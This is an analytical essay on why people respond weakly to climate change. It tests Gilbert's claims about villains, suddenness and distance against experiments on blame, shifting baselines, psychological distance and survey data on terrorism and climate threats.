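Much of the evidence comes from research on other subjects, which Markowitz and Shariff apply to the climate. They write only that seeing warming as unintentional "may decrease motivation" to right past wrongs. A well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe makes even this doubtful. *Yawning at the Apocalypse* (Brick and van der Linden, 2018) describes how he told people about a chief executive who cares only about profit and starts a programme that harms the environment as a by-product. Some 82 per cent said he harmed it intentionally. When the by-product helped the environment, only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally.

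Most people, then, will treat a side effect as deliberate if it is bad and the person responsible didn't care. They would presumably say the same of the company that keeps using a tanker it knows is leaking. People can therefore blame someone for warming even though nobody wants the planet hotter. Brick and van der Linden reply that people find it hard to care about invisible gases, and that without a clear villain they have only themselves to blame, which makes them defensive. But their explanation depends more on guilt and abstractness than on the absence of intention.

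Markowitz and Shariff also propose six strategies for campaigners:

- appeal to moral values that the audience already holds;
- stress the burdens that warming will place on future generations, more than the benefits of preventing it;
- evoke pride and other pleasant emotions instead of guilt;
- be wary of relying on money and jobs as motives;
- present the victims as members of the audience's own group;
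- draw attention to people who already behave well.

None of these involves naming a culprit. Brick and van der Linden add that advice themselves, telling campaigners to "highlight the villains" and giving Exxon Mobil's suppression of evidence as an example. The Grist article presented the diagnosis as more convincing than the remedies, and raised the question of how anyone could tell people that they are burdening their descendants without making them feel guilty.

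Later experiments on the strategies have had mixed results. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested climate messages with five different moral frames on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a person's values did not increase support for climate policy, though people thought mismatched messages were less effective. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* found that people became more willing to support climate policies that would cost them money after a task in which they weighed their own interests against those of later generations. Since the task concerned duties to people not yet born, this result suggests that moral concern can move people without outrage at anybody.

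### Giving warming a culprit

*How information about historic carbon emissions affects support for climate aid* (Charnysh, Kalow and colleagues, 2024) compared messages with and without a culprit in a survey of 5,002 Americans. One message blamed the United States for its outsized share of past emissions. The other, similar in length and appearance, showed emissions for the whole world and said that everyone was in it together. The first message increased support for helping poor countries cope with warming, though mostly among Democrats, while the second had no effect.

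In an interview with the MIT Center for International Studies (*New study examines American attitudes on global climate policies*, 2024), the researchers concluded that "a bit of blaming and shaming" works better than talk of shared responsibility, though they called the effects modest compared with those of party affiliation. The message blamed the respondents' own country, so it may have worked through guilt rather than outrage. The survey also asked about aid to victims, which is a way to make amends but doesn't by itself slow warming.

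In *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (2025), Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting had 3,031 people play two rounds of an abstract game in pairs for real money. Each player chose a safe action or a greedy one. The greedy action paid a bonus if the partner played safe, but if both were greedy, both got nothing. There was also a 40 per cent chance that a red ball would be drawn from an urn, which left both players with nothing whatever they had done.

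Among players who had been greedy and lost everything, 45 per cent of those who learned that human greed had caused the loss switched to the safe action in the next round, compared with 24 per cent of those who learned that the red ball had caused it. About a third of those who weren't told the cause switched.

The difference is striking because the cause of the first loss did not change the expected value of either action in the second round. Players had a new partner, and they already knew that about 60 per cent of players chose the safe action. Let *x* be the safe payment and *y* the bonus. The safe action paid unless the ball was red, so it was worth 0.6*x* on average. The greedy action paid only if the ball was green and the partner chose the safe action, so it was worth 0.6 × 0.6 × (*x* + *y*), or 0.36(*x* + *y*).

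So human causation alone can change behaviour, even without an enemy or new information. But the game is not a clean test of outrage. A player who lost through greed was one of the two culprits, and Diekert and colleagues mention regret and guilt among the feelings that might explain such a change. Players also had no way to punish their partners.

Oil companies would make a more obvious villain. In 2021, YouGov polled Americans about them for the Guardian, Vice News and Covering Climate Now, a group that promotes climate journalism. Vice's *Even Republicans Can Be Convinced That Big Oil's to Blame* reports that after reading what Exxon had known and denied, respondents of all parties were more willing to believe that oil and gas companies knew about climate change and contributed to it. But according to e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel messaging has won over Republican voters, poll reveals*, most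 Republicans who heard about the deception still said the public and the government should not hold the companies accountable. These respondents could accept that a company had caused harm and misled people without wanting to punish it.

A company may also be hard to see as a villain because it consists of ordinary people. Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes an experiment comparing reactions to disruptive protests against fossil fuel companies and against the general public. The researchers expected people to judge the two differently but found no difference. They suggest that participants saw neither the companies' employees nor the shoppers targeted in the other protest as especially culpable.

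Things other than a lack of feeling might also hold people back. In surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries, Stantcheva and fellow economists found that videos explaining how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only showed the effects of warming did not. People cared whether a policy would cut emissions, how it would affect poor households and what it would cost their own, and they can't learn any of that from being outraged.

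### Whether warming already has villains

Gilbert wrote that warming doesn't make us feel nauseated or angry, but some people feel both. In *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end*, a Polish interview study, a 42-year-old woman said of listening to the country's president, "I basically want to puke and I am full of contempt". Her disgust was aimed at a person, which fits Gilbert's view of what provokes moral emotion but not his view that warming can't provoke it.

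Such feelings also appear in *The strength and content of climate anger*, a survey that asked 2,046 Norwegians what made them angry about climate change. The most common answer was that humans cause it, and many people blamed particular agents, especially politicians. Angrier people supported climate policy more, and anger predicted activism better than any other emotion in the survey, but it was not associated with personal efforts to cut emissions. These are correlations, and activists may be angry because of what they learn and hear as activists. Anger can also work against climate policy. According to Faunalytics' *Does Climate Anger Lead To Climate Activism?*, about 10 per cent of the anger in the study was "contrarian", coming from people who doubted climate change or disliked the policies against it, and these people were less likely to act.

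The case for treating oil companies as the villains of climate change is that they knew what they were doing. Supran (2024), in *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak*, told a US Senate committee that the industry had deliberately denied the public accurate information, much as tobacco companies did about smoking. The Nation (2026) adds that companies such as BP and ExxonMobil have worked to deflect public anger and the policies it might encourage. If so, people don't see a villain partly because of public relations, and evolution explains less of their reaction. Even so, Frumhoff (2019), in *Yale Poll Finds Majority of Americans Think ExxonMobil, BP, Chevron and Other...*, reports that 57 per cent of Americans thought fossil fuel companies should pay for the damage from warming.

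Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* takes the opposite view and criticizes activists for blaming the whole crisis on oil companies. Part of this dispute disappears if one separates the deception from the warming itself. Supran describes evidence of deliberate deception, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted a hotter planet. A court could punish every executive who lied without closing any coal plants. Gilbert is right that warming has no mastermind, but a careless or dishonest company is enough to provoke outrage.

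Another possible reply is that the villain is "us". The blog post written against Gilbert names President Bush, the heads of oil companies and the drivers of SUVs as the faces behind climate change, and many of its American readers must have driven an SUV. This makes warming a harm with hundreds of millions of culprits, each responsible for very little. In Diekert and colleagues' game, people sometimes changed their behavior when they shared the blame, but each player bore half of it and could fully avoid causing the loss by playing safe. A driver who gives up her car prevents almost none of the warming. She may find it easier to decide that her part doesn't matter, as Markowitz and Shariff's guilty bias would predict, than to be outraged at herself.

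### Punishment and prevention

Even if campaigners could make everyone furious about a danger, people might not be safer, because they might put their effort into punishing the culprit instead of preventing the next disaster.

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, surveyed more than 400 Americans, including judges, legislators, environmentalists, economists and the heads of oil and chemical companies. In one question, a company had broken the rules and dumped waste in a remote place where it could not harm anyone. A second company, now out of business, had left identical waste on the edge of a fast-growing town, where it endangered people's health. Both sites would cost the same to clean up. About 51 per cent preferred to make the first company clean up its own harmless site rather than the dangerous one.

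Another pair of questions concerned a company that followed government standards and made highly beneficial products but had polluted the groundwater. In one version, a larger penalty would make it and other companies more likely to adopt cleaner technology. In the other, a larger penalty would make them more likely to stop producing the products. Anyone who cared about the penalty's effects should have set a higher one in the first version, but 317 of 410 people set the same penalty in both.

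These answers did depend on how the company had behaved. On average, respondents made a company that broke the rules pay 98 per cent of the cleanup costs, and one that had used the best available technology 47 per cent. A company that had met the standards of the 1960s and believed its waste was harmless still had to pay 42 per cent. Respondents seem to have based the payment on what each company deserved, and to have thought that a company that caused pollution deserved to pay something even if it was not at fault.

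The survey did not measure anger, and fewer than half of the people in each group returned the questionnaire (only 9 per cent of the legislators did). A rule that companies must clean up their own waste may also be sensible, since a company that expects the bill has a reason not to dump, and Baron and colleagues concede that the law may have good reason for it. But most of their respondents ignored deterrence when the question spelled it out, so deterrence is probably not why they favoured the rule.

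Whether outrage makes people safer depends on how much extra effort it produces and where that effort goes. Suppose a town puts one unit of effort into preventing chemical spills. Outrage multiplies the town's total effort by *k*, of which a share *s* goes to prevention and the rest to punishment. Let *d* be the amount of prevention that one unit of punishment achieves by deterring others. The town is safer than before if

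*k* × (*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) > 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that outrage triples the town's effort but three quarters of it goes to punishment that deters nobody. Useful effort is then 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 times what it was when the town was calm, so the town is less safe. If each unit of punishment instead does a fifth as much good as a unit of prevention, useful effort is 3 × (0.25 + 0.15) = 1.2 times the calm level, and the town is safer. How much good punishment does depends on the hazard, since it can deter a careless company but can't prevent a drought.

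Research since 1993 suggests several ways the effort can fail. According to studies reviewed in *Consumer Response to Food Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, people join boycotts partly to vent. Venting can relieve their feelings whether or not the company changes. People may also direct their anger at the wrong target. In a 2024 survey experiment by Viktoria Spaiser and colleagues, summarized by The Society Pages, people with authoritarian attitudes were more likely to support harsher penalties for criminals after reading about the threat from climate change.

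In a bargaining experiment on paying to prevent a climate disaster, participants knew who had inherited a history of high emissions. *The Role of Historical Carbon Emissions in Climate Cooperation* reports that this knowledge did not reduce the number of agreements, because the high emitters usually offered to pay more. When they offered too little, the others often refused, and the disaster then caused large losses. Refusing a low offer punishes the high emitter but sacrifices prevention. However, most high emitters may have been generous because they expected the others to refuse low offers.

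In one question, Baron and colleagues described two communities whose water was contaminated with the same cancer-causing chemical at the same level. In one, the contamination came from a company that had since gone out of business, leaving no one to punish. In the other, it came from a natural process. Over 90 per cent of respondents thought the two were equally important to clean up. This seems to conflict with Siegrist and Sütterlin's finding that people judge an oil spill more harshly when humans caused it. But Baron and colleagues put the two cases side by side and deliberately made the comparison obvious. People may be able to disregard the culprit when they see that two dangers are otherwise identical, but a voter who hears about a terrorist plot one week and a heatwave the next rarely gets such a clear comparison.

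## Sudden and near dangers against slow and distant ones

Two of the features on Gilbert's list, suddenness and nearness, concern time. They are easy to confuse because climate writers usually call warming both slow and distant, but they would work in different ways. People may not notice a slow change, whereas they may know all about a distant danger and still not care.

Both ideas are popular. Atkinson and Jacquet (2021), in *Challenging the Idea That Humans Are Not Designed to Solve Climate Change*, list 25 psychological barriers to climate action from a selection of publications that includes Gilbert's essay. The most common barrier is difficulty caring about remote events, which appears in 11 publications, followed by difficulty noticing slow change, which appears in 7. The evidence that slowness reduces alarm is somewhat better than the evidence that distance does.

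### Steps too small to hear

A *just-noticeable difference* is the smallest change in a sound, a light, a weight or another stimulus that a person can reliably detect. For many stimuli it is roughly a fixed proportion of the starting level, which psychologists call Weber's law after the nineteenth-century physiologist Ernst Weber. If *I* is the starting level and *k* the proportion, people notice a change of size Δ*I* when

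Δ*I* / *I* ≥ *k*.

Gilbert's humming refrigerator relies on this. Suppose that people need a 2 per cent change in loudness to notice it, and that the hum grows 0.5 per cent louder every week. No weekly step reaches the threshold, so a cook who compares this week's hum with last week's hears no difference. But the steps multiply, and after 52 weeks the loudness has grown by a factor of

1.005⁵² ≈ 1.30.

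The refrigerator is now about 30 per cent louder, fifteen times the smallest sudden change the cook could have noticed.

The cook misses the change only because she compares each week with the one before. Over four weeks the growth is just over 2 per cent (1.005⁴ ≈ 1.02), so a neighbour who visits once a month and has a good memory for sounds should notice a change every time. Anyone who played a recording from January in December would find the difference obvious. People also sometimes detect changes below their usual threshold, so the cook might notice one of the 52 weekly changes.

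The temperature outdoors can change by ten degrees overnight, and everybody feels it. Such swings hide a climate trend of a fraction of a degree per decade, so even a person with perfectly accurate senses would need years of records to find it. Brügger, Dessai and colleagues (2015) point out in *Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change* that climate is by definition an average of the weather over several decades, and nobody can experience an average directly.

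Most people learn about warming from news reports and graphs, and a graph that puts 1940 next to 2020 serves the same purpose as the recording of the refrigerator. People can also care about things they can't perceive. Atkinson and Jacquet give the example of religion, which matters enormously to many people even though it concerns things nobody can see or feel. The just-noticeable difference shows how a slow change could escape attention, but only research on the climate itself can show whether warming does.

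### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

People would make the cook's mistake about climate if they compared this summer with the last few summers instead of with those of fifty years ago. Researchers call this a *shifting baseline*, because the standard for normal moves with the change. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for it in 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They picked out posts containing weather words, checked the sorting by hand on 6,000 posts, and counted the weather posts for each county and week. Their fixed reference was each county's average temperature for the same week of the year in 1981–1990.

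The method relies on some places having warmed or cooled more than others. Two counties might both have a January week 3°C colder than in the 1980s, but it could be the first such January in one county and the sixth in a row in the other. People should post about the cold equally often in both counties if they compare the weather with the distant past, but less often in the second if they compare it with recent years. Moore and colleagues also allowed for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, and general differences between counties, seasons and years.

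People posted more about extreme weather when it was new, such as unusual cold in cold weeks and unusual heat in hot, humid ones. But after about five years of repeated exposure, they no longer found a cold spell of 3°C worth mentioning. Their idea of normal seemed to come from the weather two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

Moore and colleagues turned this into a formula. The temperature that people expect in year *y*, called *B*, is a weighted average of the actual temperatures *T* in those earlier years:

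*B*(*y*) = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8),

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose a place warms steadily by *r* degrees a year. It is then *r* × *k* degrees warmer than it was *k* years ago, so the gap between the actual and the expected temperature is

*T*(*y*) − *B*(*y*) = *r* × *L*,

where *L* is how many years back people look on average. If *r* is 0.05°C and *L* is 5 years, the gap is 0.25°C. It is 0.25°C after ten years of warming, and it is still 0.25°C after sixty, when the place has become 3°C hotter. By this formula people respond to the speed of the warming and ignore how far it has gone, which is very close to what Gilbert means by suddenness.

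The researchers then applied their formula to 40 climate simulations of the United States in which emissions stay high through the century. The country grew much hotter, but the gap stayed only slightly above zero, and in 26 per cent of years the temperature was lower than the formula predicted people would expect.

People evidently went on disliking extreme temperatures after they stopped mentioning them. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather, and found that it worsened in extreme temperatures even after five to ten years of exposure. They call this a "boiling frog" effect, after the untrue story that a frog will sit in slowly heating water until it dies, although the frog in the story doesn't notice the heat.

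That makes the number of posts a doubtful measure of alarm. People tend to post about what surprises them, and someone very worried about warming may have nothing new to say in her fifth hot August. But in a first check by Moore and colleagues, county-level belief in climate change did correlate with recent temperatures measured against the shifting baseline, even after they accounted for total warming since the 1980s. They consider this link preliminary.

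The evidence is also weaker for heat than for cold. Interest in hot weeks seemed to fade even faster, but the estimates were less precise, and they became very uncertain when the analysis included hot places with dry air. The formula comes from the cold weeks and covers only average temperatures. Moore and colleagues expect that people would find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

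### The lake that stopped freezing

If people react to sudden change, the same slow warming should alarm them more when it looks sudden. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this with two kinds of graph in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, the manuscript of *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). They told 799 Americans about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Half saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each winter, with dots along a "froze" line and a "did not freeze" line.

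The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend over time was equally strong in both versions, and they included no sudden shifts. Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 10. A later experiment with 247 people used the records of five real lakes.

| Average rating | Fictional town, temperature graph | Fictional town, lake graph | Real lakes, temperature graph | Real lakes, lake graph |
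|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much climate change has affected the place | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| How much the temperature has changed | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| How much the frequency of freezing has changed | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The differences on the first question are moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations for the fictional town and 0.5 for the real lakes. Oddly, people who had seen no temperatures perceived a larger temperature change than people who had just looked at a graph of it. The effect persisted when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so people probably hadn't just failed to spot the rise.

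Liu and colleagues think the lake graph creates an illusion of a sudden break. In another experiment, with 398 people, 73 per cent of those who saw a lake graph reported a point where the pattern changed markedly, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. In both groups, people who reported a break also thought climate change had affected the town more. This is only a correlation, and people who already worry about warming may be quicker to see both a break in the graph and an effect on the town.

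To explain the illusion, the researchers wrote a statistical model that looks for a break in a series of yearly observations *X*. For each year *i*, it calculates

P(break at *i* | *X*) ∝ P(*X* | break at *i*) × P(break at *i*).

The first term on the right is how well the data fit the idea that one constant pattern held up to year *i* and another held afterwards. The second is how likely a break in that year seemed beforehand, which the researchers set equal for all years. When a lake gradually freezes less often, its record tends to start with long runs of frozen winters and end with long runs of ice-free ones, so a break somewhere in between fits quite well. Temperatures vary widely from year to year, and the model can attribute much of a gradual rise to this scatter. It therefore spread the probability of a break over more years for temperatures than for lakes. When the researchers set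 the scatter in the model lower than it really was, the probability for temperatures became more concentrated too.

So the illusion may come from the data as much as from human psychology. But the model only estimates where a break fits best and doesn't allow for a steady trend, so it can't show that a careful statistician would fall for the illusion.

People may also mind losing a skating lake more than a rising temperature reading. Liu and colleagues tested this with 200 people by giving the same yes-or-no graphs different labels, either "froze" and "did not freeze" or "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The more emotional "froze" labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but not when it was plain.

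The experiment supports Gilbert better than most because the researchers kept the trend the same and changed how sudden it looked. But the effect was limited, since people who saw the slow, smooth temperature curve still rated the impact of climate change 6.6 out of 10. Participants also saw eighty years of data in one sitting, so the experiment shows how people read a record of slow change, not how they respond to living through it. They judged how much a town had changed, which doesn't measure how worried they were or what they would do about it.

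Telling people that change *will* be sudden may do less to raise their sense of risk. In an online experiment in 2020, almost 400 people each read one of several messages about climate change. Those told that warming would pass tipping points and become abrupt thought abrupt change more likely than those told it would be steady, but they did not think climate change was a greater risk overall.

### What psychological distance predicts

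People may not notice a slow danger, but they can neglect a distant one even when they know about it. *Psychological distance* is how far away something seems in time, place, likelihood or social relation. A flood that may hit strangers on another continent in 2080 is distant in all four ways.

The usual prediction is that people worry more about a danger that seems closer, and so do more about it, because it is easier to picture and more relevant to them. Economists and psychologists have also found that people value an outcome less the later it comes, which they call temporal discounting. Many campaigners have therefore tried to make global warming seem closer, for instance by showing what it will do to the audience's own town. Brügger and colleagues call this "proximising".

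According to construal level theory, people experience only the present directly and have to construct everything else in their minds. A woman on a crowded bus in a heatwave smells the stale air and feels the sweat on her back. When she imagines a heatwave thirty years from now, she has no such details, so she thinks of it in general terms. The theory predicts that people think about distant things in terms of broad values and about close things in terms of practical details. Distance therefore changes what they consider when they decide, but it has no fixed effect on how much they care.

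Suppose this woman cares about the environment. If someone asks her about a fuel tax that would start in ten years, she may consult her values and support it. If the tax starts next month, she may think about what it costs to drive to work and oppose it. Making the problem seem closer could reduce her support when her values favour action but the practical details count against it. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered*, likewise argue that reducing distance should change how people make decisions but not, by itself, make them more willing to act.

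### Experiments that bring warming closer

When Brügger and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2015, they knew of only three experiments that varied distance alone. One gave people texts about climate trends either in their region or in the whole country. Another showed participants floods from rising seas, either in the British city where the study took place or in continental Europe. The closer version did not increase support for addressing climate change in either of these experiments.

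The third experiment looks more favourable, but the researchers did not compare its two posters with each other. One was about a local effect of warming, such as forest fires or a beetle infestation, and the other was about sea levels rising around the world. The local poster made people more willing to act than no poster did, and the global one did not. A study that could only tell effects above 4 points from chance might, for example, find that the local poster raised willingness by 5 points and the global one by 3. Only the local poster would then seem to work, even though the 2-point difference between them might easily be luck.

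Living through a disaster brings climate change closer than a poster does, but studies of disasters also disagree. Britons who had recently been through a flood were more worried about climate change and more willing to save energy than other Britons, but other studies found no such difference. The results are more consistent among people who think climate change caused what happened to them. This isn't strong evidence that closeness increases concern, since people who already worry about climate change are probably more likely to blame it for a flood.

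In one British survey, people worried more about climate change if they expected it sooner, closer to home and among people like themselves, but those who saw it as a distant threat were more motivated to act. Reynolds (2024), in *Do we really think climate change is a distant threat?*, describes similar findings, in which people who expected serious harm to society but little to themselves strongly supported climate policies, particularly if they thought developing countries would suffer. Harm to distant victims can evidently motivate people, perhaps because they see helping as a moral duty.

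Brügger and colleagues suggest two further reasons for the mixed results. First, people have to care about the place a message focuses on, and some feel little for their home town but a great deal for the planet. Second, those who do care may find the threat overwhelming, especially if they see nothing useful they can do. They can then feel better by avoiding the subject, doubting the science or deciding that governments should deal with it. Gilbert has said that most people don't know what they could do about warming, so by this reasoning, showing them a flooded street near their house could make them avoid the subject.

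### How near people already think warming is

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) disputes the assumption in all these experiments that warming seems far away to begin with. It reviewed 27 opinion polls from around the world and concluded that most people think climate change is happening now and close by. In one poll, according to Reynolds, 82 per cent of European respondents, 76 per cent of Americans and 98 per cent of Chinese said it was affecting their everyday lives. Grist reports that as early as 1997, 48 per cent of Americans in a Gallup poll thought global warming had already begun.

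The answers depend heavily on the question. In a British poll that Reynolds also mentions, only 21 per cent said that climate change had already affected them significantly. A person can also believe that warming has begun and still expect the worst of it long after her death. In a 2019 poll of 150,000 people in 142 countries, nearly 70 per cent thought climate change posed a worrying risk to their country within the next 20 years. Campaigners tend to assume that people place the danger much further off, but 20 years is still not near in the way that Gilbert's baseball is. The polls refute the claim that most people think of warming as somebody else's problem in a remote future, but they don't show that it feels immediate.

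Van Valkengoed and colleagues also examined 30 studies of attempts to make climate change seem closer, and Grist reports that over 80 per cent of them found no evidence that this increased climate action. That makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one. If the effect were large enough for each study to have a 4 in 5 chance of detecting it, only about 6 of the 30 would miss it. If it were so small that each study had only a 1 in 5 chance, about 24 would miss it.

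Some of the attempts may have failed because they did not make climate change feel closer. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues tried to make it seem closer in time and in social relation, and found that people's sense of distance did not respond consistently. If a message doesn't change how distant climate change feels, the experiment can't show what effect nearness has.

The largest recent test is more encouraging for campaigners. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 ways of changing people's views on the climate in 63 countries. *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* reports that, among 59,440 participants, reducing psychological distance increased belief that climate change threatens society more than any other method did. A different method, making people feel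 more connected to other generations, increased support for climate policies the most. It reduces the distance between people but doesn't bring the danger any closer in time. Both methods may still have had small effects, since these results only rank them against the others.

So nearness has changed what people believe and how much they worry more reliably than it has changed what they do. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell recommends focusing less on making climate change seem closer and more on making action cheaper, easier and more obviously useful. He also reports that the share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24 per cent in 2018 to 42 per cent in 2022, almost certainly in part because of the 2019–20 bushfires. Those fires were sudden, near and destructive, killing people and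 destroying homes, so we can't tell from the rise in concern which of these qualities alarmed Australians.

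## Whether public reactions to terrorism and climate change fit the argument

Public reactions to terrorism and climate change can show whether Gilbert got the comparison right, although, like the Australian fires, they can't show which of the four features matters. His argument fits what the American government did after September 2001 fairly well, but fits poorly with how worried people say they are.

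### American policy after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Within a week, Congress authorized the president to use military force against those responsible. By the end of November it had also widened the government's surveillance powers through the Patriot Act and set up a federal agency to screen airline passengers. A year later it created the Department of Homeland Security. American troops invaded Afghanistan in October 2001 and Iraq in March 2003.

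Over the same years, the government did very little about the climate. In March 2001, President Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that would have committed the United States to cutting its emissions. In October 2003, the Senate voted 55 to 43 against a bill to cap emissions.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares the two responses in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change* (2007). He points out that the Iraq War had by then cost the United States more than it could have expected to pay under the Kyoto Protocol. But this compares the actual cost of a war with the forecast cost of a treaty. The Bush administration had expected the war to cost much less, and it had aims in Iraq besides preventing terrorism. The comparison shows what the country spent, which may be far more than voters would have agreed to in advance.

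Ordinary Americans changed their behaviour too. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites an estimate that fear reduced demand for air travel by as much as 30 per cent. It also cites surveys in which almost half of Americans strongly agreed in 2001 that the government must stop terrorism even if this intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003, only 30 per cent did. Terrorists were no less hostile in 2003, so their intent can't explain the fall, though fading memories could.

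### Sunstein's explanation

Sunstein's explanation does not depend on what threatened our ancestors. He attributes the difference to *bounded rationality*, which means that people decide with limited information and rough rules of thumb. Americans, on his account, carried out an intuitive cost-benefit analysis. They believed that fighting terrorism would make them much safer at an acceptable cost, and that cutting emissions would do little for them in the near future. Sunstein names four influences on this analysis:

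- the *availability heuristic*, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind;
- *probability neglect*, or paying attention to how bad an outcome would be and hardly any to how likely it is;
- outrage;
- myopia, or giving too little weight to the future.

Sunstein had already applied the idea of probability neglect to terrorism in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003). He argues that people neglect probability when their emotions are strong, and that terrorists exploit this. Suppose a bomb would kill 200 people. The expected loss is 0.2 deaths if the chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000, and 0.0002 if it is 1 in a million. The first danger is a thousand times worse, but someone who thinks only about the 200 deaths will pay the same to prevent either.

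Outrage and myopia closely resemble Gilbert's immorality and nearness, so the two explanations overlap. But availability doesn't require an enemy, since a flood can come to mind as easily as a bomb. Sunstein also differs from Gilbert on what would move people, since none of his conditions involves a villain. He expected Americans to support significant steps on climate change only if the steps seemed cheap enough, or if new information, perhaps from a memorable incident, persuaded them that they had much to gain fairly soon.

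Gilbert's rule ranks dangers, but governments have to choose between remedies, so the cost of acting matters. Suppose the police in the hypothetical town could stop the bomb plot for $1 million, preventing 2 expected deaths. Closing the town's coal plant would cost $50 million and prevent almost none of the 200 expected deaths from heat, because one town's emissions make almost no difference to the climate. A council could therefore pay the police and keep the plant open without being biased towards acting against enemies.

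The council might also spend $20 million on shade trees and air conditioning for the elderly, which would prevent 100 of the deaths from heat. That is 5 deaths prevented per million dollars, compared with 2 for the police. If the council ignored this option as well, it would be making the mistake Gilbert describes.

American politicians had raised this kind of objection to Kyoto before the attacks. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Even a senator who was very worried about warming could have supported that resolution.

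### What people say about each threat

People's stated concerns are harder to reconcile with Gilbert's essay. In 2018, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organization, asked 27,612 people in 26 countries whether various things were a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their country. According to *Climate change seen as top threat but US power a growing worry* (2019), climate change was seen as the top threat in 13 countries, the militant group Islamic State (ISIS) in 8 and cyberattacks in 4.

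Atkinson and Jacquet write that climate change ranked first in most of these countries, but 13 of 26 is exactly half. In their American figures, climate change scored 59 per cent, ISIS 62 per cent and cyberattacks from other countries 74 per cent. Both threats that outranked climate change involve an enemy, as Gilbert would expect. But ISIS led climate change by only 3 points, which is a tiny gap if, as the theory holds, one danger sets off the brain's alarm and the other does not.

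The small lead may be partly due to the wording, because ISIS is only one group and had lost most of its territory by 2018. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) reports that in March 2020, 70 per cent of Americans called terrorism in general a major threat, compared with 58 per cent for climate change. In the same survey, as Covid-19 was reaching the United States, 76 per cent called the spread of infectious diseases a major threat. A virus that was near and sudden but had no intentions therefore worried more Americans than terrorists did, which fits poorly with Gilbert's contrast between anthrax and influenza.

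The newest survey in the series, from early 2025, covers 25 countries. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* gives the median for each threat, which is the figure for the middle-ranked country.

| Threat | Median of 25 countries calling it major, 2025 | United States, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| False information online | 72% | 70% |
| Condition of the global economy | 70% | 60% |
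| Terrorism | 69% | 61% |
| Climate change | 67% | 51% |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 60% | 50% |

Across the 25 countries, almost equal shares of people called climate change and terrorism major threats. Climate change led in 14 countries, terrorism led in 10, and the two tied in Brazil. Some of these leads are too small to be meaningful, such as the one-point lead for climate change in Japan. The state of the economy, an impersonal threat, worried people about as much as terrorism did.

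Climate change ranked as the top threat in 13 countries in Pew's 2018 survey and in none in 2025. The rankings are not directly comparable, because Pew changed its list of threats, which in 2018 did not include false information or disease. Concern about climate change has also fallen, but by less than the rankings suggest. *Global climate change as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) reports drops since 2022 in many rich countries, including 11 points each in Greece, Italy and the Netherlands. In many places, concern remains higher than in 2013.

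Concern about the two threats can differ widely within a country. In Hungary, 72 per cent called climate change a major threat and 39 per cent said the same of terrorism. In Israel, about a year and a half after the Hamas attack of October 2023, 42 per cent called climate change a major threat and 89 per cent terrorism. Israelis had good reason to expect another attack, so their greater concern about terrorism might reflect the real danger as much as any special sensitivity to enemies.

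Pew asks about threats to the country, and people may answer differently when asked about threats to themselves. Columbia Climate School's *Evolutionary Psychology of Climate Change*, an older article that presents Gilbert's argument, reports that fewer than half of adults worldwide saw global warming as a threat to themselves and their families.

### Atkinson and Jacquet's objections

Atkinson and Jacquet object to the idea that human nature explains the slow response to climate change. Their first of four objections, which they support with the Pew figures, is that such explanations ignore how much people differ. The share who called climate change a major threat in 2018 ranged from 38 per cent in Israel to 90 per cent in Greece. Within the United States, 68 per cent of Democrats but only 20 per cent of Republicans called it very serious in a 2015 survey. They argue that any barrier there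 lies in political ideology rather than human nature. They add that much of the psychological research comes from the United States, where people worry less about the climate than in most countries.

More recent figures show the same divide. Poushter and colleagues found that 84 per cent of American liberals and 20 per cent of conservatives called climate change a major threat in 2025. The pattern is reversed for terrorism. *Terrorism as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Australia, 47 per cent of people on the right called terrorism a major threat, compared with 20 per cent of those on the left.

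Such differences don't refute Gilbert outright, because people might all react to enemies in the same way and still disagree about who the enemies are. An American liberal may blame oil companies for a heatwave that a conservative attributes to ordinary weather, and each might be reacting as Gilbert says people do. But their disagreement would then come from their beliefs about heatwaves, which they learn from politicians, newspapers and friends.

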